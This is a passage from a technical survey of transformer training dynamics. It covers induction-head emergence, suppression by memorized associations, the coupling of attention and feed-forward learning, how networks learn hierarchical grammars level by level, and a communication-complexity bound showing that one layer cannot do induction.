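and emergence is complete after a time of the same order. If the sequence is twice as long, the plateau lasts about twice as long. Raising r from 1 to 3 makes it about four times as long, and reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles it.

The logarithm arises because the induction head's scores depend on the product of its query and key weights. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and the two stay equal in size, so both grow exponentially from σ. The position weight that learns the fixed rule enters the scores directly, so it changes quickly from the start.

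The factor (1 + r)²L comes from the size of the induction component, which is small in a long sequence because its target is an average of roughly L random numbers. At the start, induction contributes a loss of order 1/[(1 + r)²L], compared with r²/(1 + r)² for the fixed rule.

This plateau grows linearly with sequence length, whereas the one Muşat and colleagues found grows quadratically. The finished first layer probably explains the difference. In their equations, a finished previous-token head would raise the initial rate for β from about 1/(2N²) to about 1/N once γ is close to one.

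Wang and colleagues use separate heads and separate outputs for the fixed rule and induction, and once the first layer has stopped training, neither affects the other's gradient. The fixed rule comes first because it is faster to learn, and it does not slow induction down.

### How stored associations suppress the induction circuit

When a stored rule and an induction circuit predict the same token, the stored rule can take away the other circuit's gradient. Musat and colleagues prove this in their 2026 paper for the two-layer model described earlier, with δ as the coordinate for memorized partners. The result depends on two properties of the data:

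- f_r is the fraction of tokens that are rare and have no partner to memorize.
- f_v is the fraction of queries about common tokens in which the correct answer differs from the usual partner. For example, a first name that usually goes with one surname may go with another in a particular document.

A model that has memorized the partners can answer a fraction (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v) of queries without using the context. The remaining fraction is f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v. Let g be the induction circuit's expected gradient without stored associations, and let |V| be the vocabulary size. With stored associations, the expected gradient is

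[f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v] · g + O(|V|e^(−δ) + 1/|V|)

When the stored answer is correct and δ is large, the loss on that query is almost zero, so it contributes almost no gradient to the induction circuit. When the token is rare, the stored associations have no effect. When the stored answer is wrong, the correct token still has a low probability, so the gradient is nearly the same as before.

Suppose 10% of tokens are rare and 5% of queries about common tokens have an unusual answer. The factor is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the induction circuit receives about one seventh of its original gradient. If the associations are fully learned from the start and the error terms are negligible, gradient flow takes about seven times as long to form the circuit. An optimizer that adjusts its step size to the size of the gradient could reduce this delay.

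With a vocabulary of 1,000 and δ = 12, the two error terms are about 0.006 and 0.001, ignoring constants. They are added to the gradient and do not shrink with it, so they can be larger than the induction circuit's gradient early in training. For example, in the associative recall equations with 100 pairs, the gradient for β is about 0.00005 at the start of the plateau. As stated, the theorem therefore constrains the early plateau only if the vocabulary is very large and δ is high.

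The theorem also assumes the stored associations are already there and does not prove that they form first. In Musat and colleagues' experiments, δ levelled off well before the three induction coordinates had grown much. Bietti and colleagues had earlier found a similar order, with the global bigram learned before the induction head. The suppression factor does not apply directly to the unigram stage on Markov chains, because unigram counts improve predictions without fully solving a fixed share of the queries.

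Burstiness, the tendency of a word or association to appear several times in one document and not at all in most others, has the opposite effect. Suppose the context contains n blocks and the one that answers the query appears b times. Musat and colleagues prove that, when n is much larger than b, the induction circuit's gradient is b times as large as with a single copy, up to a relative error of order b/n. Each copy contributes the same signal, and the unrelated blocks contribute nothing on average. The error arises because all the blocks share one softmax denominator.

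With 100 blocks and four copies of the relevant one, the gradient is about four times as large, with a correction on the order of 4%. In the example with a suppression factor of 0.145, this would raise the gradient to about 0.58 of its value without stored associations or repetition. These results agree with earlier experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Musat and colleagues cite. In those experiments, in-context learning emerged most readily from data with many rare tokens, bursty sequences and varied associations.

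## Attention and feed-forward layers trained together

In most of the proofs so far, the feed-forward layers are absent, fixed, or trained while attention is frozen, as in Chen and colleagues' parent selector. In an ordinary transformer, a feed-forward layer follows each attention layer, and gradient descent changes both at every step. In *JoMA*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that in a simplified layer the feed-forward weights determine the attention scores throughout training, which leaves one set of equations to solve instead of two.

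### A relation that training conserves

The model receives a context followed by a query token. Let x_l be the fraction of the context that consists of token l. The query has one attention score z_l for each possible token, and token l contributes

b_l = x_l exp(z_l) / A

to the layer's output. In softmax attention, A makes these contributions sum to one. Tian and colleagues also study "exp attention", where A is a constant. Hidden node k of the feed-forward layer has a weight v_kl on each token and outputs

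h_k = φ(Σ_l v_kl b_l + ξ_k)

Here φ is the activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. The term ξ_k is the node's response to the query token, which reaches the node through the residual stream.

Let g_k be the rate at which the loss would fall if h_k increased, and let φ′_k be the slope of the activation function at node k. Under gradient flow,

dv_kl/dt = E[g_k φ′_k b_l]

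dz_l/dt = Σ_k v_kl E[g_k φ′_k b_l]

The same expectation appears in both equations, so the second can be rewritten using the first:

dz_l/dt = Σ_k v_kl dv_kl/dt = d/dt (½ Σ_k v_kl²)

Integrating gives the relation

z_l = ½ Σ_k v_kl² + c_l

where c_l is a constant that equals zero if all weights start at zero. A token therefore gets a high attention score when the hidden nodes have large weights on it, whether positive or negative.

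For exp attention, this result is exact and holds for any activation function. It requires fixed, orthonormal token embeddings and attention scores that are trained directly as free parameters, rather than as products of queries and keys. Every training sequence must also end in the same query token. If the data mixed several query tokens, the feed-forward weights would combine gradients from all of them, and the calculation would give only the sum of each token's scores across the queries.

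For softmax attention, the relation becomes

z_l = ½ Σ_k (v_kl² − b̄_l ‖v_k‖²) + c_l

where b̄_l is the average attention to token l and ‖v_k‖ is the length of node k's weight vector. This version assumes that b̄_l stays constant during training and that attention is uncorrelated with the gradient signal. The first assumption is awkward in a theory of how attention changes. In small experiments with a linear activation function, Tian and colleagues nevertheless found that the formula's scores correlated strongly with the actual ones.

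Substituting the relation for exp attention into the equation for a single hidden node, and leaving out constants, gives

dv_l/dt = Δ_l exp(v_l²/2),  with Δ_l = E[g φ′ x_l]

Attention now appears only as the factor exp(v_l²/2), which speeds up learning for tokens that already have large weights. Δ_l is large if token l often occurs with the query and its presence is informative about how the node should respond.

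### Sparse attention that becomes denser again

If φ is linear, φ′ is always one. Tian and colleagues assume that the statistics of the gradient arriving from above are stationary, which makes each Δ_l a constant. The solution is then

√(π/2) · erf(v_l/√2) = Δ_l t

where erf is the error function, which approaches one for large inputs. (The paper prints v_l/2 inside the error function, but this does not affect the conclusion.) The weight with the largest |Δ_l| goes to infinity, while all the others stay finite. Attention becomes sparser and sparser until it falls on a single token.

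With a nonlinear activation function, Δ_l changes during training because the node learns mainly from contexts that activate it. Tian and colleagues prove a formula for this change when attention is uniform, the contexts come from several clusters that are each symmetric around a mean, and the gradient signal is constant within each cluster. They then simplify the formula by fixing the length of the weight vector at one and assuming that the node responds to a single cluster. Near the cluster's direction μ, adding the attention factor back gives

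dv_l/dt ∝ (μ_l − v_l) exp(v_l²/2)

Every weight now has a finite target. A token that often occurs with the query has a large μ_l, so it is salient and its weight converges sooner. The weights of less salient tokens reach their targets later.

Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, with A more salient, and all weights start at zero. In the linear case, Δ is 3 for A and 2 for B. In the nonlinear case, the targets are 3 for A and 2 for B, so both versions start at the same speed. The last column gives B's share of the attention if the two tokens are equally frequent in the context.

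| Activation | Time | Weight on A | Weight on B | Attention to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Linear | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 42% |
| Linear | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Linear | 0.417 | 3.0 | 0.96 | 2% |
| Linear | 0.418 | infinite | 0.97 | 0% |
| Nonlinear | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 42% |
| Nonlinear | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 18% |
| Nonlinear | 0.68 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2% |
| Nonlinear | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 4% |
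| Nonlinear | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 7% |

In the nonlinear case, attention to B falls to a minimum of 2.2% and then rises to 7.6%. A final theorem shows that log(1/δ_l) eventually grows at a rate proportional to exp(μ_l²/2), where δ_l is the remaining fraction of the distance to the target. In this example, the rate for A is about 12 times the rate for B.

This theorem is rigorous for the simplified equation, but the equation's derivation is not rigorous. The derivation uses a formula proved for uniform attention even though attention here is non-uniform. It is also accurate only near the target, but the example starts at zero. The example also needs targets larger than the derivation allows. If the weight vector has length one, no target can exceed one, and the speeds can differ by a factor of at most √e (about 1.65). With targets in the same 3:2 ratio but scaled to length one, attention to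 B falls to about 45% and the rebound is less than 0.01 percentage points. Scores add up over hidden nodes, so a layer with many nodes could show a larger effect, but the theorem covers only one node.

### From one layer to a hierarchy

Tian and colleagues argue that learning the less salient tokens late, which has no obvious benefit in a single layer, helps a deeper network learn hierarchical data. Their data come from a tree whose top variable is the class of the sequence. Below it are layers of hidden binary variables, each equal to its parent with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Each variable in the bottom layer determines whether a particular token appears in the sequence.

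Suppose tokens l and m have their nearest common ancestor H levels up in a tree of depth L. If m appears, the probability that l also appears is

½ (1 + ρ^(2H) − 2ρ^(L−1)ρ₀) / (1 − ρ^(L−1)ρ₀)

The number ρ₀ is close to one when each class switches on only a few of the variables below it. When ρ and ρ₀ are both close to one, the probability that l appears given that m appears is roughly 1 − H/L. For L = 10 and ρ = ρ₀ = 0.99, each token appears in about 5% of sequences, and this probability is 0.90 when H = 1, 0.50 when H = 5, and 0.13 when H = 9.

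This formula is a theorem, but the account of how a multi-layer transformer uses these co-occurrences is qualitative:

1. In the lowest layer, attention first picks out tokens that share a near ancestor with the query, because they occur with it most often.
2. A hidden node that responds to such a group comes to represent the ancestor.
3. The next layer treats these nodes as its tokens. Nodes with a near common ancestor are often active together, so attention combines them next.

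Tokens with only a distant common ancestor occur together less often, so the lowest layer is slow to connect them directly. Meanwhile, the upper layers can learn the connection through the ancestors.

To check whether hidden nodes represent the tree's variables, Tian and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on data from three-layer trees. For each hidden variable, they found the node in the corresponding layer whose activity correlated most strongly with it. The average correlation was about 0.95 or higher in the lowest layer. In the layer above, it was 0.81 for one of the simplest trees and 0.55 for one of the most complex. The test used trained models, so it does not show the order in which the groups formed.

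### Attention sparsity in trained models

In 2023, Tian and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in transformers trained from scratch on Wikitext2 and Wikitext103, two collections of Wikipedia articles. They measured the entropy of attention, which is low when attention is concentrated on a few tokens. In one-layer models, entropy fell and then rose. In deeper models, entropy followed a similar curve in the top layers but not in the lower ones. Large learning rates made attention extremely sparse. The runs with the predicted fall and rise had the lowest validation loss.

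The pattern was weaker in saved checkpoints of larger language models, OPT-2.7B and three Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In these models, the feed-forward weights provided better evidence. If a few salient tokens dominate at first, the weight matrix should become closer to low-rank and later regain rank. Tian and colleagues measured this using the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to a matrix. The stable rank fell and then rose in the top layers but only fell in the bottom ones. They attribute the difference to interactions between layers, which their equations do not model.

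Later measurements give little support for a general return to denser attention. *DSV* (2025) reports that median attention sparsity in a video-generating transformer rose from 0.81 after 50,000 training steps to 0.92 after 300,000. *MTraining* (2025) found that sparsity stayed near 94% during long-context training of Qwen2.5-3B, with no upward or downward trend. These studies use other measures of sparsity and other kinds of training, so they don't test the prediction directly.

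Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, give a reason why attention might keep sharpening. Suppose a softmax has to learn a very concentrated distribution, and let β be the typical size of its scores. In their theory, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/β, so gradient flow gives

dβ/dt ∝ 1/β²,  and therefore β ∝ t^(1/3)

The scores keep growing, but more and more slowly. In Pythia models, Liu and colleagues found that the scores of some attention heads grew at close to this rate late in training. Other heads could still rebound, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that heads generally do. The two theories differ because the simplified nonlinear equation gives every weight a finite target, whereas a softmax would need infinite scores to concentrate completely.

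### Which layer learns first

The conserved relation also implies that attention lags behind the feed-forward layer early in training, which later work supports more clearly. With zero initialization, the attention score z_l is half the sum of the squared feed-forward weights, so a single weight of 0.1 gives a score of only 0.005. β lags behind γ in the same way in Muşat and colleagues' equations.

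*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (2024) proves this order for a model that has to detect whether two target words both appear in a text. The attention matrices and a linear feed-forward layer train together. At first, the feed-forward layer quickly aligns with the two words, while the attention matrices stay close to their starting values.

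Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, ask whether this order is necessary. Their one-layer model has to recognize whether a sequence contains a certain symbol. They prove that training succeeds with one gradient step on the output weights, then one large step on attention, then more training of the output weights. If training starts from uniform attention and the attention step comes first, there is always some target symbol the model cannot learn, however well the output weights are trained afterwards. As in Bietti and colleagues' freezing experiments, the output weights must be informative before attention can learn.

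When the attention and feed-forward layers trained together on an alphabet of 50 symbols, attention began to move noticeably at step 31 and was nearly concentrated on the target by step 127. The theorem covers only staged training. The order of training may matter less when there are several heads. On a task that required detecting two symbols, a four-head model reached 94% accuracy with only its attention trained, 93% with the three-stage procedure, and 99% with joint training. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads' random output weights already favoured a target symbol, which gave those heads' attention a useful gradient from the start.

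*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) compares the interaction between attention and feed-forward weights to that between two consecutive linear layers. It also finds that models learn sparse attention faster from less diverse data, although more diverse data are better if training continues long enough.

### What the joint analysis leaves out

The relation between attention and feed-forward weights depends on the simplified attention scores. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) identified the quantities that gradient flow conserves, whatever the data, in a single-head attention layer with separate matrices Q, K, V and O. For almost all weights, the only such quantities are QQᵀ − KKᵀ, VVᵀ − OOᵀ and functions of these, none of which involve the feed-forward weights. The three researchers did not determine whether a complete transformer also conserves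 quantities that link attention and feed-forward layers.

The optimizer matters too. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version of the widely used Adam optimizer in which each update depends only on the sign of the gradient. In numerical checks, they found no conserved quantities for an attention layer, except when the matrices were reduced to single numbers. In Tian and colleagues' model with one hidden node, sign updates would give z_l = |v_l| instead of v_l²/2. Attention scores would then grow as fast as the feed-forward weights, and the early lag would mostly disappear.

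To extend their equations to several layers, Tian and colleagues assume that the gradient statistics each layer receives from the layers above stay constant. This assumption holds when only one layer trains at a time. They argue that it holds approximately in joint training because the weights change gradually, but they do not bound the error. When upper layers start to use a feature that a lower layer has just learned, the gradient reaching the lower layer changes, but the equations omit this feedback.

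The model also represents the context only by how often each token occurs. Without information about order, it cannot form a previous-token head and therefore cannot learn an induction circuit. The argument about hierarchies describes how one layer can build on another through feed-forward features, but the theorems do not cover a later head that uses an earlier head's output in its queries or keys.

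## Learning tree-structured data level by level

Tian and colleagues' account of how a deep network builds a hierarchy was mostly qualitative. Later work tests the idea with random hierarchical grammars. For these grammars, researchers can calculate exactly how well a model could predict using only some of the levels, and compare that with a network's performance during training.

### A random hierarchical grammar

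A grammar of this kind is a set of rules for replacing one symbol with s others. L levels of replacement turn a single root symbol into a sequence of s^L tokens, and the network receives only these tokens.

The best-known version is the random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has V symbols at each level, and each symbol has m equally likely rules. Each rule replaces the symbol with a random string of s symbols, chosen so that no string has two possible parents. The rules are the same in every sequence, so the network has to store them in its weights.

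The following grammar has two levels and is small enough to work through by hand. Its rules have unequal probabilities, and the root is X or Y with equal probability.

| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| X | CC (0.9), CD (0.1) |
| Y | DD (0.9), DC (0.1) |
| C | AA (0.5), BB (0.5) |
| D | AB (0.8), BA (0.2) |

For example, X can become CC, and the two Cs can then become AA and BB, which gives the sequence A A B B.

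### Belief propagation on a small tree

Suppose the first three tokens are A A A and the fourth is masked. Belief propagation is an algorithm that computes the exact probabilities of the missing token by passing messages along the branches of the tree. The upward message u(z) at a node is the probability of the visible tokens below it if its symbol is z. The downward message d(z) is the probability that the node's symbol is z, given only the visible tokens outside its branch. For a node with two children,

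u(z) = Σ_b,c P(z → bc) u_left(b) u_right(c)

d_right(c) ∝ Σ_z,b P(z → bc) d(z) u_left(b)

and the downward message to the left child has the same form. At a visible token, u is one for that token and zero for all others. At a masked token, u is one for every token. In the example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Going up, only C can produce AA, so the first hidden symbol is C.
2. Going down, only X can have C as its first child, so the second hidden symbol is C with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1.
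3. The third token is A. If the second hidden symbol is C, the rule must be C → AA and the masked token is A, with weight 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If it is D, the rule must be D → AB and the masked token is B, with weight 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
4. Dividing by the total weight gives A a probability of 0.85 and B 0.15.

A model that had learned only the rules for C and D would assign C and D equal probability and give B a probability of 0.62. Learning the upper level therefore reverses the prediction.

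The advantage of belief propagation is its speed. A binary tree with 16 tokens and four possible symbols has about a billion combinations of the 15 symbols above the tokens, but belief propagation needs only one pass up the tree and one pass down.

### Cutting the hierarchy at a chosen level

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) used belief propagation to find out which levels a transformer has learned at each point in training. Their grammar has four symbols and four levels. Each symbol produces a pair of symbols at the next level, and the same rules apply at every level. The 16 possible pairs are divided equally among the four symbols, and each symbol's four pairs have random, unequal probabilities. Any of the 4.3 billion sequences of 16 tokens can therefore occur, but the main training sets contained at most 262,144.

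The experiments use a filter that removes the correlations above a chosen level k. Garnier-Brun and colleagues draw the symbols at level k independently of one another, given the root, each with the same probabilities as in the full tree. They generate everything below level k by the normal rules.

| Filter level k | Block size in tokens | Remaining correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | the full hierarchy |
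| 1 | 8 | full rules within each half |
| 2 | 4 | full rules within each quarter |
| 3 | 2 | full rules within each pair |
| 4 | 1 | none, except through the root |

When k is above zero, different blocks are related only through the root. Each filter has its own version of belief propagation, BPₖ, which is exact for data filtered at level k. BP₃ applied to unfiltered data gives the predictions a model would make if it had learned the rules for pairs and how each pair depends on the root, but nothing about the levels in between.

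The transformers had four layers with one head each, and no causal mask, so every position could attend to later ones. Some learned to identify the root and others to fill in one masked token. In both tasks, the predictions of networks trained on the full hierarchy were first closest to BP₄, then to BP₃, and so on down to BP₀. The networks therefore learned short-range correlations first, then longer-range ones, one level at a time. In the root task, accuracy on heavily filtered test data rose at first and later fell, because the networks began to rely on long-range correlations that the filter had removed.

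Learning to identify the root took about 10 passes through the training data, and learning to fill in masked tokens took about 1,000. The root label gives the network direct information about the top of the tree, but with masked tokens the network has to learn the upper levels from weak correlations between distant tokens.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also trained networks on filtered data and tested them on the full hierarchy. The networks were as accurate as BPₖ for the filter used in training, even though BPₖ is no longer the best method on the full hierarchy. The masked-token networks also gave probabilities close to the exact ones, though less so on uniformly random sequences. These results are good evidence that the networks compute nearly the same function as belief propagation, but they could do so by different steps.

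### Attention maps and the tree

The attention maps give some evidence about the steps. In masked-token networks trained with k = 4, attention was nearly uniform. With k = 3 it concentrated on neighbouring tokens, and with weaker filters it formed larger blocks, about the size of those in the data. In networks trained on the full hierarchy, early layers combined nearby tokens and later layers combined larger groups, the same order in which belief propagation moves up the tree.

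To test this further, Garnier-Brun and colleagues froze a trained network and used small separate networks, called probes, to predict a token's ancestors from its vector in the residual stream. After each layer, the probes were accurate for ancestors up to the corresponding level and worse for higher ones. The pattern still appeared when the probes were trained on only the first and last positions, which makes it less likely that the probes had learned the grammar themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, likewise found that in transformers trained on more complex grammars, information about ancestors appears gradually, both from layer to layer and over the course of training.

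Belief propagation on a four-level tree takes about eight steps, four up and four down. Garnier-Brun and colleagues constructed a transformer that needs only one layer per level, or four in total, because it prepares the downward messages while it computes the upward ones. For their grammar, this takes 28 dimensions per token, and the trained networks had 128. They present the construction as a proof that such a solution exists, not as a description of the trained weights.

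The network also does not need one layer for each level of the tree. In the root task, three-layer networks did almost as well as four-layer ones, and only one-layer networks needed far more data. The orderly attention maps may therefore depend partly on giving the network as many layers as the tree has levels.

### Grouping symbols that have the same parent

A network can learn the lowest level without first learning the levels above it because all strings with the same parent have the same relationship to the rest of the sequence. Once the parent is fixed, the choice among its rules doesn't affect the other tokens. In the small grammar, the first pair of tokens changes the probabilities of the second pair as follows.

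| First pair | Second pair AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| BB | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| AB | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| BA | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The rows for AA and BB are identical, as are those for AB and BA. A learner that groups pairs with matching rows recovers the hidden symbols C and D, up to their names. It can then replace each pair with its group and repeat the process. Each replacement halves the length of the sequence and removes one level from the grammar.

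Gradient descent tends to form such groups. In the one-step formula that Bietti and colleagues used, the weights from an input depend on how much more often than usual it appears with each answer. So if every pair has its own input vector, two pairs with the same parent get output vectors that point in the same direction, although the more common pair gets a longer one.

The amount of data needed depends on how strong these correlations are. Suppose the task is to predict the root, and s = 2. For each pair of tokens at the bottom of the tree, the learner has to estimate the probabilities of the possible roots. If the rules are random, these probabilities differ between pairs with different parents by about m^(−L/2), up to smaller factors, because every level of random choices dilutes the information about the root. There are mV possible pairs, so in N training sequences a given pair appears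 at a given place about N/(mV) times, and the error in the estimates is around √(mV/N). The difference exceeds the error when N is at least of order

m^L × (a polynomial in m and V)

In this task, the bottom level is the hardest to group because it is farthest from the root, so this much data is also enough for the levels above. Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that a shallow network would need about m^(s^L) sequences. For m = 4, s = 2 and L = 4, the main factor is 256 for a deep network and 4.3 billion for a shallow one.

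A token correlates most strongly with its nearest relatives in the tree. A model trained to predict tokens therefore learns the lowest level most easily and needs more data for each higher one. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that transformers trained on too little data learn the rules only up to a certain level, which rises with the number of examples.

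The argument requires correlations between short strings and the root. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, note that rules designed to remove these correlations make learning practically impossible for long sequences. The favourable scaling therefore holds for typical random grammars, but not for all hierarchical data.

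### A proof for convolutional networks

The clustering argument shows that the data contain enough information, but not that gradient descent finds it. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that gradient descent does find it for a deep convolutional network, which applies the same weights to each group of s neighbouring symbols. The network has one layer per level of the grammar, and each layer applies a fixed random nonlinear function followed by a trainable matrix.

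The layers are trained one at a time, from the bottom up. Each layer learns to predict the root directly from the first group of s symbols at its level, while the layers below stay frozen and the layers above are ignored. With a squared-error loss and a small penalty on large weights, each stage is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The best prediction from one group is the vector of root probabilities given that group. This vector is the same for all groups with the same parent, so the layer's outputs form one cluster per hidden symbol. The random nonlinear function in the next layer then maps combinations of different clusters to nearly perpendicular vectors and keeps members of the same combination close together. The next layer can therefore treat its inputs almost as if they were distinct tokens. Most of the proof shows that the small errors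 within clusters do not grow too large from layer to layer.

The theorem assumes the following:

- The network's designer knows s, so each layer combines the right symbols.
- Every level has V symbols, every symbol has m equally likely rules, and no string has two parents.
- At each level, no possible string is much rarer than average in the first position.
- Strings with different parents at level l have root probabilities that differ by at least K m^(−l/2), where K is not too small.

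Under these conditions, training succeeds with high probability, and the number of training sequences needed is at most m^L/K² times a polynomial in m, V, s and L. The width and the number of gradient steps are also polynomial in these quantities and m^L. Ren and colleagues show that random rules usually satisfy the last condition if the number of symbols and rules grows slowly with sequence length and the random draw keeps the first symbol of each string evenly distributed. They prove that deep networks can learn efficiently, but the claim that shallow networks cannot is a conjecture supported by experiments.

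A search found no corresponding proof that a transformer learns one level per layer. Such a proof would have to show how attention learns which positions belong together, since this grouping is built into the convolutional network but not the transformer. It would also have to cover layers that train at the same time. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the grammar's, but they set its weights by hand and prove nothing about training.

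### Trees of varying shape

In the grammars so far, every sequence has a tree of the same shape, so each position always has the same relatives. In natural language, the model also has to find out where each phrase begins and ends. Parley and colleagues allow each symbol to become either two or three symbols. This creates ambiguity, because a string such as ABC might come from one symbol, or AB might come from one symbol and C from another.

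The correlations with the root still allow a learner to infer the rules one level at a time. Parley and colleagues give an algorithm that does this and predict that the required amount of data grows as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size. Convolutional networks and transformers both followed the predicted scaling on the root task. This suggests that transformers use the same correlations, but the match does not show how their weights change.

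Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, tracked transformers as they trained to predict the last token of a sentence. The grammar had three levels, eight symbols per level and 1,872 possible tree shapes. Parley tested the transformers on sentences in which every symbol has three children, a shape that occurs in only about one in 8,000 training sentences.

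The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at values that Parley could calculate from the grammar. Each plateau corresponds to a level of hidden symbols that the model can use. Early in training, the models used only the last two or three tokens and a few of the first layers. By the end, the middle layers held information about the highest level of the tree, and the later layers used it to predict the token.

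This layout resembles the upward and downward passes of belief propagation, or more exactly of the inside-outside algorithm, which generalizes belief propagation to unknown tree shapes. For a fixed tree, Doshi and colleagues describe a full version of belief propagation for next-token prediction that takes 2L − 1 steps, and a shortcut that takes L + 1 steps and does the whole downward pass at the end. Their trained transformers resembled one or the other, depending on the number of training sentences and how often those sentences mixed two artificial languages. A transformer can therefore use one layer for a given level of the tree on the way up and another on the way down.

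### Dense and sparse grammars

Transformers do not always learn the levels separately. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) varied how evenly probability is spread over each symbol's rules. Their grammar has two levels and produces sequences of four tokens. The probability that symbol a becomes the pair bc is proportional to exp(βE), where E is a random number fixed for each rule. The grammar is dense when β is small, with many rules in regular use, and sparse when β is above 2, with only a few rules in use per symbol, however large the vocabulary.

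The transformers had two blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and all their weights were trained together. Their task was to predict the fourth token from the first three. The third token is the fourth token's sibling, and the first two belong to the other half of the tree. The lowest possible loss was calculated for predictions from the sibling alone and from all three tokens.

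| Grammar | Learning from the sibling | Learning from all three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (β = 1.2) | time proportional to V | time proportional to V³ |
| Sparse (β = 6) | time proportional to √V | time proportional to √V |

On the dense grammar, the loss first fell to the level possible with the sibling alone, then plateaued. With 48 symbols, this plateau made the second stage take roughly 1,000 times as long as the first. Doubling the vocabulary doubles the time for the first stage and multiplies the time for the second by eight. On the sparse grammar, the loss fell in one step, even though the first two tokens provided more information relative to the sibling than they did in the dense grammar.

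Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta explain the times for the sibling with a simple table of scores, one for each pair of tokens, trained with the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size. When random variation between batches dominates, a score that has to change by D needs about

t ≈ Dσ / (η|μ|√B)

steps, where μ is the mean gradient, σ its standard deviation for a single example, η the learning rate and B the batch size. Let C be the typical amount by which the probability of a pair of tokens differs from what independence would give.

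| Quantity | Dense grammar | Sparse grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Required change D | V²C | ln V |
| Mean gradient | C | 1/V |
| Standard deviation | 1/V | 1/√V |
| Steps with Adam | V | √V ln V |
| Steps with plain gradient descent | V² | V ln V |

In the dense case, weaker correlations reduce the gradient and the required change by the same factor, so C cancels. The formula requires small batches, and the transformers' batches of 128 were too large in the sparse case, so the formula is only a heuristic there. It also does not explain the V³ stage, in which the model has to use the hidden symbols. This stage is the most relevant to composition, but its exponent has so far only been fitted empirically, at 3.04 ± 0.34.

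### One block compared with two

If a model learns a hidden symbol in one layer and uses it in the next, removing a layer should hurt the model most when the levels are learned separately. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta tested this by training one-block and two-block transformers on the same grammars.

At β = 2, the boundary between dense and sparse, the two models learned equally well at first. The one-block model then stalled above the lowest possible loss, while the two-block model reached it. This comparison used four vocabulary sizes from 16 to 48, with eight runs each. At β = 6, over a similar range of vocabulary sizes with six runs each, the models performed almost identically throughout training, with the one-block model at most slightly slower.

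The results fit the idea that depth helps when a model has to represent hidden symbols, and that a model can learn a sparse grammar without representing them. However, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta call this evidence preliminary. They did not run the comparison on the clearly dense grammar with β = 1.2. The two settings they compared also differed in more than sparsity, since the models at β = 2 were half as wide as those at β = 6 and were trained with smaller batches.

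A wide enough one-block model could probably represent this task, even though the one in the experiment failed. Its heads could collect the three context tokens at the last position, and its feed-forward layer could store an answer for each of the V³ possible contexts, or about 110,000 with 48 symbols. The experiment therefore shows that a second block helps at this width and with this training, which is a weaker result than the depth bounds known for chains of lookups.

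## How many layers a chain of lookups needs

A depth bound covers every possible setting of the weights, so it holds however a model is trained. Induction, the simplest case, is a single lookup. Two layers with one head each can do it on very long sequences, but a single layer's size has to grow in proportion to the sequence's length.

### Why one layer is not enough for induction

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove this by treating the transformer's computation as a message from one person to another. Alice has a string of k bits, f₁ to fₖ, and Bob has a number i from 1 to k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must name the bit fᵢ. This problem, called INDEX, requires a message of at least k bits. With fewer bits, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would give the wrong answer for one of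 them when i is a position where they differ.

A transformer that does induction would solve INDEX. Alice and Bob form the sequence

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … eₖ fₖ ?

where Bob sets eᵢ to "?" and every other e to 0. The final "?" has one earlier occurrence, at eᵢ, and the next token is fᵢ, so induction outputs Alice's bit. If Alice has 1 0 1 and Bob has i = 2, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ? and the answer is 0.

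In a one-layer model, Alice knows the query at the last position, because it always comes from "?". She also knows the keys and values at her own positions, because they depend only on her bits. Each head's output is a ratio of two sums, which split into Alice's terms and Bob's:

output = (A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B)

Here A is the sum of Alice's value vectors times their unnormalized attention weights, and Z_A is the sum of those weights. Alice sends rounded values of A/Z_A and log Z_A, and Bob computes the rest. With h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision, her message takes at most Chmp bits for some constant C. Since the sequence has n = 2k + 1 tokens,

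hmp ≥ k/C = (n − 1)/(2C)

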